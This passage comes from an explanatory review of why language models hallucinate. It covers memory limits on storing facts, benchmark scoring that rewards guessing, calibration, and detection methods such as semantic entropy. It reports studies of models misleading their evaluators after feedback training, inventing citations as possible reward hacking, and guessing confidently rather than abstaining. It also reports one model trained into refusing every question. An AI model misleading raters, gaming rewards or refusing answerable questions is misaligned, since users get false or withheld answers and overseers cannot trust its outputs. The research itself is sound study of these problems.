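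The DeepSeek model also answered reworded questions. After learning 512 facts, it was wrong 3.5% of the time when the question had a familiar form, 15.2% when it was a paraphrase and 19.4% when it expressed the relation differently. With 8,192 facts, the error rates were 33.4%, 57.1% and 62.6%. A test that repeats the training wording can therefore make a fact look better learned than it is. On strings the model had never seen, the error rate stayed at about 90% throughout.

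These results show that errors on seen facts can arise separately from errors on unseen ones, but the results fit the formula only loosely. At rank 4, the adapter's 11.8% error on 2,048 facts means that it stored at least 5,000 bits. If it could always store that much, the bound would allow error rates as low as about 54% with 8,192 facts and 73% with 28,672. The measured rates were 70% and 88%, so the adapter stored much less in total when it had more to learn, which a fixed budget doesn't explain. Facts may have interfered with one another during training, or the training may have been too short, since each fact appeared only 20 times (two wordings in each of ten passes). A rank-4 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, which in principle is plenty of room for 28,672 digits. Wang and colleagues say that rank is only a stand-in for memory and that the models do not implement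 the ideal code.

### The cost of telling facts from non-facts

Wang and colleagues assume that their learner knows which questions it has seen without using any of its memory to store this. In the 200-question example, recording which 100 questions it has seen would take about 196 bits, more than its entire memory limit. This matters for abstention because a model has to recognise that it lacks a fact before it can decline to answer for that reason.

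Guo and Li study how much memory that recognition takes. They imagine a huge collection of plausible statements, of which a small random subset are facts. The model sees every fact in training, and all the other statements count as false. The model gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact, and a hallucination is a non-fact with a high score. The model never has to guess about a fact it hasn't seen, so the singleton-rate argument for errors does not apply.

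They prove that when facts are a tiny share of the collection, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of non-facts:

KL = Σ F(x) × log₂(F(x)/G(x))

F(x) is the share of facts that receive the score x, G(x) is the share of non-facts that receive it, and the sum runs over all scores. The divergence is zero if facts and non-facts get the same mix of scores, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart. The minimum memory for given error limits is the smallest divergence possible within those limits.

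In the simplest case, the model gives every fact a score of 1 and wrongly gives the same score to a share ε of the non-facts. Then F(1) = 1 and G(1) = ε, so the sum reduces to log₂(1/ε). Accepting 1% of non-facts therefore requires log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per fact, and halving ε takes one more bit per fact. If the collection is unlimited, no finite memory can bring ε to zero.

A counting argument gives the same number. If a state of the memory accepts 1% of all statements, the chance that it accepts every one of n randomly chosen facts is 0.01ⁿ. To have a suitable state for any set of n facts, the model needs about 100ⁿ states, which takes about 6.6 bits per fact. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s from work on Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list and sometimes wrongly report that it is. Guo and Li's theorem extends this result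 to scores between 0 and 1 and to models that also forget some facts. If the model may reject 10% of the facts, a 1% false-acceptance rate still requires about 5.5 bits per fact.

A 1% rate of accepting non-facts is high when a question has many possible wrong answers. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at that rate a model would accept between three and four false birthdays per person. Reducing that to one false birthday takes about 8.5 bits of memory per person, as much as storing the true birthday.

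### Why false confidence is the cheapest error

Guo and Li prove that neither forgetting some facts nor giving doubtful statements a middling score is the best strategy for a model with limited memory when errors are measured by log-loss. This penalty is −ln x for a fact with a score of x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact with the same score. Pretraining uses a penalty of the same kind.

A model that forgets a fact gives it the low score that most non-facts get. Log-loss heavily penalizes this, and the penalty is infinite if the score is 0. Hedging on non-facts is wasteful if no fact gets the same score. For example, if the model gives a score of 0.5 only to certain non-facts, it has already used the memory needed to separate them from the facts, so it could lower their score to 0 and avoid the penalty without using more memory. The model saves memory only when it gives non-facts exactly the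 same score as facts.

The unique best solution gives every fact the same high score, gives a share q of non-facts that score too, and gives all other non-facts 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so the memory budget alone determines q. With 4.3 bits per fact, for instance, q is 5%, and the shared score is about 95% if errors on facts and non-facts count equally.

No threshold can then remove the hallucinations without also rejecting facts, because some non-facts have the same score as the facts. Real models are not exactly at this optimum, but a related result applies to any rule that accepts or rejects statements, however it scores them. For a given amount of memory, a stricter rule can reduce false acceptances only to a certain level before it has to reject more facts.

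### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small models to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from fresh random strings. In the model with one parameter per string, most true strings and a visible group of wrong strings got the same high score. Its scores used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When Guo and Li penalised errors on true strings more heavily in training, the model recognised more true strings but also accepted many more wrong ones. In one run the minimum was about 1.6 bits per string, for which the formula gives a q of about a third.

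They also trained adapters for Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. In some runs it learned 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a valid check digit, so the model could not reject them by their form. In all twelve runs, the scores were 14–22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off. At rank 4 the adapters stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter, compared with about 2 in the models trained from scratch, so usable memory was again far below nominal capacity.

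These tests support the predicted shape of the errors for one task, judging single statements after training on examples labelled true or false. Pretraining has no such labels, and a chatbot writes statements instead of scoring them. The random strings also match the theory's assumptions by design. The ISBNs are more realistic, but they are nearly random too, apart from their first few digits and the check digit.

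### Learned rules and memorised facts

Real knowledge combines isolated facts with rules that connect them. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that has learned the rule need not store the third fact. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extended the theory to such cases. They divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

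- the rules,
- the "atomic" facts, which the rules do not determine,
- a record of which examples happened to be in the training set, which is of no use for answering questions.

All three draw on the same budget. Suppose a model retains C bits in total, of which the rules take up at least C_rule and the record of training examples at least C_gen. If it recognises all n atomic facts, and these are rare among plausible statements, its false-acceptance rate is at least

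2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

For example, a model with 8,000 bits of memory and 1,000 atomic facts to store could accept as few as 0.4% of false statements if it had no rules to learn. If the rules take 2,000 bits, the lowest possible rate is 1.6%. A model can therefore reason correctly and generalise well, and still accept false statements about isolated facts.

Xu, Guo and colleagues trained models with between 0.66 million and 18.4 million parameters on a network of made-up relationships with 24,704 atomic facts. They then counted the false statements each model accepted, meaning those that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring true one. When they raised the number of rules from 16 or 256 to 6,400 and kept the number of training facts the same, models of equal size generally accepted more false statements. Larger models accepted fewer, and some accepted none. The experiments did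 not measure the three kinds of information separately, so they support the idea of a shared budget but not the formula.

Rules can also save memory. When Wang and colleagues made each invented fact determine the answers to ten questions, the error rate with 8,192 questions was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent. A model stores a rule once and saves memory on every answer that follows from it, but this leaves more room for facts that no rule covers only if the total saving exceeds the memory the rule takes up.

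### How far the theory applies to real knowledge

Both bounds assume that facts are random, but few of the facts people ask about are. The dates of a footballer's career narrow down his birth year, and a French politician was probably born in France. Such patterns reduce the number of bits needed to store a fact, so the bounds overstate the difficulty for much of history, geography and science. They apply best to phone numbers, ISBNs, exact dates and case citations. They may also help explain why models invent references. The singleton rate explains this poorly because titles tend to appear in many places. A title could be common enough for a model to have seen it, but the model could still have stored it too coarsely to reproduce it, though none of these experiments tested that.

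The bounds also count every fact equally. People ask about some facts far more than others, and training text repeats the popular ones more often. A model that uses most of its memory for popular facts can answer most questions correctly and still be unreliable about everything else. The 59% in the example is therefore not an estimate of any chatbot's error rate.

The fixed budget is the weaker assumption. Developers can enlarge a model, train it for longer or remove junk from its data, and a system that retrieves documents does not need to store their contents in its weights. Nobody has measured how many bits a commercial model devotes to isolated facts, so the theory can explain why a model makes errors on facts it has seen but cannot predict how often. The theory also does not make such errors inevitable, because a finite amount of memory is enough for perfect recall when the number of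 possible answers is limited, as it is for birthdays.

The mathematics confirms Chiang's point that a lossy store can return plausible errors without marking them. But when an answer is simply right or wrong, the best lossy code returns most answers exactly and the rest completely wrong. "Blurry" is the wrong word for these errors, because lost detail in a JPEG tends to leave every part of the picture slightly off. They are more like the errors of the photocopier in the same essay, which printed wrong room sizes in sharp figures.

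Language models discard well over ninety-nine per cent of their training text, yet they still answer most common questions correctly, because text is full of repetition and regular patterns. Chiang also expected a program that discards ninety-nine per cent of a text to fabricate much of what it rebuilds, but how much it fabricates depends on how much of the text is unpredictable and how much room is left for that part. Regular patterns also let a model produce text it never stored. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on enough web text without duplicates, the models completed passages from the training set word for word about as often as passages they had never seen.

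## How training and grading reward guessing

A missing or badly stored fact leads to a false statement only if the model answers anyway. Post-training teaches models, to some extent, to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would say this more often if the tests that developers use to compare them gave any credit for abstaining.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that some answer always meets this condition. If at least one answer on a finite list must be right, the probabilities on the list add up to at least one, so at least one of them is above zero and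 a model graded this way should never abstain.

In an example from OpenAI, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses "September 10." On a hypothetical test of 1,000 birthdays, a model might know 500. If it abstains on the rest, its accuracy is 50.0% and it makes no errors. If it guesses, it should get one or two more right, raising its accuracy to about 50.1%, but it should also give about 499 false birthdays. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the guessing version higher.

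Test scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, designs and algorithms. A technique that prevented those 499 false birthdays would therefore look slightly worse. Reinforcement learning can reward guessing more directly. In this kind of post-training, the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is one for a right answer and zero otherwise, the model is trained to guess when it is unsure, because only a guess can earn the reward.

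Web search raises the chance of a correct answer for many questions. But when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than abstaining, as OpenAI's preprint notes.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in mid-2025 graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The ten came from four well-known leaderboards. Two of these, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each belong to a single benchmark: SWE-bench, which has 2,294 programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

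The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

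Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration, but Kalai and colleagues do not consider this a measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question incorrectly with 0% stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the full HELM collection contains tests that reward abstention. In a question from one of them, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the ten were influential, and Google and OpenAI had both published results on several of them or on closely related benchmarks.

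### SimpleQA and two OpenAI models

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Its grader sorts replies into right, wrong and no answer. Developers often quote only the share of right answers, although the test's creators did not intend it as the main result. Kalai and colleagues gave the test to two small OpenAI models, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to guess when unsure:

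| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many false answers. If each error lost even a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would score higher, with 0.139 points per question compared with 0.129 for o4-mini.

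GPT-5-mini is also more accurate when both models have to guess. It then answers about another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rises by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers are therefore wrong, so most of its abstentions were sensible. OpenAI had earlier published similar figures, in which o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before it answers got 22% right and 26% wrong.

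Developers can evidently resist the pressure from accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than the older model.

### The correctness threshold

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

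p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p × (1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. With L = 0, the threshold is zero and guessing always pays. To set a particular threshold, a test designer can use L = t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (OpenAI's preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of p:

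| Threshold t | Penalty L | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third.

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version that penalizes errors.

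Several Indian entrance exams penalize errors or have penalized them in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. L is hard to choose because the harm from an error depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually matters much less than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that deducts one point per error, which sets the threshold at 50% for every question.

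Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in the question, for example that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. They call this an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the penalty is hidden and a model has to guess it. A model that rarely abstains will do best if the penalty is small, but a model that abstains more often will beat it if the penalty is large. Under an open rubric, a single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

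OpenAI's preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds. The model does not have to state probabilities, which avoids replies such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

The preprint recommends adding these rules to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would do little to change developers' priorities if they still advertised results from tests that reward guessing.

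### A consistency check under both kinds of scoring

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple error-reducing technique on SimpleQA to see how scoring affects the case for using it. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". This can catch made-up answers because they tend to vary from one attempt to the next, as the three false titles for Kalai's dissertation did. It misses errors the model repeats, and it discards a correct answer when the other attempt gives a different one.

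The table shows results without and with the check. The first two columns are for plain questions, and the last is for questions that stated the scoring rule for a penalty of 1. The share of wrong answers is the difference between the published scores for penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
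| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalty was stated, the check raised all four models' scores.

The check would also have raised scores under a penalty the models didn't know about. On the plain questions, if a point is deducted per error after the fact, Gemini scores 0.43 without the check and 0.52 with it. Telling the models the rule helps separately, because they can adjust to it. Even without the check, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

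Kalai and colleagues also report that their technique raised accuracy slightly when the question said that errors carried no penalty, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini. But in that case they used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. A developer could get both benefits only from a system that switches procedures according to the stated rule.

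At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still far too rarely.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised and warn against using it to rank the models, which they ran at default settings without adjusting for cost. They also concede that closed rubrics have one advantage, since real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that follows a stated threshold well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess…", which are often what a user needs.

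The experiment shows which scoring rules would make this technique look worthwhile, but not that developers would build more cautious models if leaderboards changed their rules.

### What human ratings may reward

As well as using benchmarks in post-training, developers collect people's ratings of replies, often by asking which of two replies is better. They can then train a reward model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. A rater who doesn't check the facts can judge only how good a reply looks. Such a rater may prefer a specific, confident false answer to an admission of uncertainty, and training will then make false answers of this kind more common.

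There is some evidence that people can approve of replies that are not true. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to do so. This result concerns misleading replies in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of confident wording.

Naboulsi built an artificial rater that judged replies only by how many citations they had and whether the citations' format, author names and journals or courts looked plausible. It had no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred a model's post-trained reply to its earlier one in 86% of pairs. When both replies had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. Its preference therefore depended on the number of citations and hardly at all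 on how scholarly they looked.

The test shows that a rater who counted sources without opening them would favour post-trained models. No people rated these replies, so the test can't show how many human raters behave like that. The claim that ratings favour confident wording is plausible, but this evidence supports it much less directly than the benchmark survey supports the claim about grading.

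### Training models to abstain

Models vary widely in how often they abstain when given the option. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and allowed them to reply "NA" for species they did not know. The share of names they classified anyway ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score, so the test cannot detect excessive caution.

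In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on medical entrance exam questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1 and an abstention earned a reward r that they varied between runs. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below (1 + r)/2.

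| Reward r | Threshold | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 abstaining is never better than guessing. Neither model abstained in the first row, as this arithmetic predicts.

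Before training, Qwen was right 65.4% of the time, wrong 27.3% and abstained on 7.3%. Training with r = 0.3 removed 17.0 percentage points of wrong answers, but also 17.4 points of right ones. The average reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.50 because the answers Qwen gave up were right only about half the time, well below the 65% threshold. But a user would lose more than a quarter of the right answers.

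Such training can fail, as it did with Granite. When trained with r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which guarantees an average reward of 0.30. The version trained with r = 0 answered about a fifth of the questions and would have earned about 0.32 under the same reward, so the incentive to answer was very small.

Abstention was harder to teach on mathematics problems without answer options. Granite almost never abstained on these before training, so the algorithm had hardly any abstentions to reward. Reinforcement learning with r = −0.25 raised its share of right answers from 46% to 66%, but it still never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it to abstain before reinforcement learning, using examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, this version answered 35% of the problems correctly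 and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. It made fewer errors than the version that never abstained, but gave only about half as many right answers.

A more targeted approach did worse. When Jha and colleagues replaced only the answers to questions that Granite had got wrong, the final model was right 21% of the time and wrong 34%. They suspect that the abstentions, about 60% of the training data, were too many for the model to recover from.

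The models are small, and the test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in Qwen's errors from 27% to 10% is large enough to be credible. The results show that a reward can control how often a model abstains, but it may take careful tuning to stop the model from abstaining too much.

### Invented citations as a test of the incentive

If training rewards replies that look well supported, it may encourage models to invent sources. Naboulsi investigated this as a possible case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a substitute measure of a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is a well-sourced answer, and the substitute measure is whether the answer contains citations. He publicly registered his hypotheses and methods before running any models.

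The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third asked about things for which no source existed, so any citation that answered one of these last questions had to be false. Naboulsi put each question to three open base models, each at four stages from the end of pretraining to the finished assistant, making twelve versions in all. He used four prompts: the bare question, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search checked any that the databases did not confirm.

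This table gives the share of replies with at least one invented citation, across all twelve versions:

| Sources asked about | Bare question | Citations requested | Uncertainty invited | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Real but obscure | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Nonexistent | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Asking for citations nearly tripled the rate of invention even for well-known sources, perhaps because the prompt demanded at least two. Inviting the models to express uncertainty cut the rate for nonexistent sources from 55% to 14%, so the models could have avoided many of these inventions without new knowledge.

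The effect of asking for citations depended on training. In post-trained models, the request raised the estimated rate of replies with invented citations from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase. In the three base models, the rate fell from 9% to 1% when citations were requested, mainly because the models mostly stopped citing anything. When Naboulsi later added three more models, the increase in post-trained models was almost the same, but one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, also invented more citations when asked for them.

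Post-training also raised the rate across all four prompts. For obscure sources, it rose from about 5% in base models to 57% in finished assistants. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from sample replies, before any training on preferences, so preference training is unlikely to be the main cause in these models.

To separate the effect of rewards from that of missing knowledge, Naboulsi compared how steeply the rate of invented citations rose with post-training for different kinds of question. He reasoned that if a model invents sources only because it can't recall real ones, it should treat obscure and nonexistent sources alike, since it can produce neither. If rewards were responsible, he expected the steepest rise for obscure sources, where he thought the incentive to invent would be strongest. The results did not support this. With twelve models,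 the odds of an invented citation rose 1.09 times as fast per training stage for obscure sources as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen models, that chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction.

This counts against the idea that post-training teaches models to invent sources specifically where real ones are hard to recall. It is weaker evidence against a general incentive to supply sources, which would raise the rate for every kind of question, as happened here. Naboulsi notes that the effect of asking for citations could also come from models simply following instructions. A post-trained model that is told to cite two sources and knows of none may invent them even if training never rewarded deception.

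The exact percentages are uncertain. In a hand check, which Naboulsi did alone, about a fifth of the citations the software had marked as invented were real. The software also accepted some false citations. Before he corrected for this, the rise in post-trained models was smaller but still large, from 32% to 57%. A reply also counted as a failure if any of its citations was invented, so models that cite more will fail more often. The study included no closed commercial models.

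The study therefore does not separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of rewards. To do that, researchers would have to change the reward during training and check whether models invent fewer sources, which Naboulsi names as the next step. Jha and colleagues did change the reward, though for exam answers, and Granite went from answering every question to answering none. Rewards can determine whether a model guesses, but neither study measures how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from their developers' rewards.

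## What a model registers about its own uncertainty

Naboulsi's models invented far fewer sources when the prompt invited them to express uncertainty. This suggests that a model's internal calculations contain some signal of when an answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers have looked for this signal in the probabilities a model computes, in how its answers vary and in the activity of its network. They usually find one, but it is imperfect, and the wording of the reply often doesn't reflect it.

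### Calibration before and after post-training

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. OpenAI tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model gave each option with how often that option was correct.

Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six of them on MMLU before and after post-training. It measures expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate this, the paper sorts the options into ten bands by the model's confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of options in each band.

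| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6% → 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7% → 10.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3% → 24.2% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0% → 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2% → 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3% → 24.5% |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points. The researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format and found that the format accounted for only 2.7 of those points.

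Multiple-choice questions are a special case because the whole answer is one token. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

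The explanation extends the earlier argument that pretraining keeps miscalibration small. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning for a certain group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from it would lower the training loss, so pretraining should produce that change if it is easy to learn. It is easy only if the network can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This condition fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet taken. Pretrained models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed on it.

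The theory also does not guarantee calibration once training stops using the pretraining loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The version fine-tuned on sample replies with the pretraining loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies did not. Rewards for correct answers have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small Qwen and Gemma models, and the scheme that rewarded only correctness produced the most overconfidence.

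Outsiders lack the pretrained versions of closed chatbots, so they can measure calibration only in the finished product. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o. On the hard questions in SimpleQA, *BAS* (2026) reports errors typically between 60% and 90% for five models. The evidence for newer commercial models is indirect. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the others that Kalai and colleagues tested kept answering too often despite a stated penalty for wrong answers, as overconfident models would.

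### Asking, sampling and probing

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model each of the four options of an MMLU question separately and asked how confident it was, in per cent, that the option was correct. The calibration error averaged about 61% across the six post-trained models. Answering "100%" every time would give an error of 75%, since three in four options are wrong. Asking whether the option was correct and reading the probability of the token "true" also takes one short extra question, but the average error was lower, at about 29%.

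Sampling costs more and doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. For *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked for what they call confabulations, false answers that change with the random draw. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their method samples several answers to the same question and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the semantic entropy:

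SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The sum runs over the meanings c, and P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers with meaning c, scaled so that the values of P(c) add up to one. If the developer hides the probabilities, P(c) can be the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

Take an invented example in which a model gives five answers about when a bridge opened: "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "1934" and "The bridge opened in 1929". The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

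−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The entropy would be 0 if all five answers gave the same year and ln 5, about 1.61, if each gave a different year. Entropy computed over the exact wording would be 1.61 here, because no two answers use the same words.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on six open models and five sets of questions, sampling ten answers per question. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

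| Method | Extra work for each question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples and comparisons of meaning | 0.790 |
| Probability of "true", with the samples shown | Ten samples and one question | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | Ten samples | 0.691 |
| Classifier on internal activations | Almost none after training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy ranks a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. A second language model compares the answers in pairs to group those that mean the same thing. If all ten answers to a question differ, it has to check 45 pairs in both directions, for a total of 90 checks. The grouping can also produce false alarms. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998, and the method counted these as different meanings.

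This result is compatible with the calibration figures for post-trained models, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model can be overconfident overall and still tend to give its correct answers higher scores than its wrong ones. *BAS* used a set of questions with known answers to convert each stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that confidence level, and calibration errors fell to a few per cent. However, this conversion can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same stated confidence.

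The last row of the table is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a network's activations whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers each layer computes as it processes text, so a probe can use them in a single pass, as in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses the same idea to estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling.

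Probes tend to fail on new kinds of question. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found substantial drops in performance for every method it tested. One likely reason is that probes learn shortcuts. For example, a probe may learn to detect length if the wrong answers in its training set happen to be longer. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length alone did not predict whether the word was accurate.

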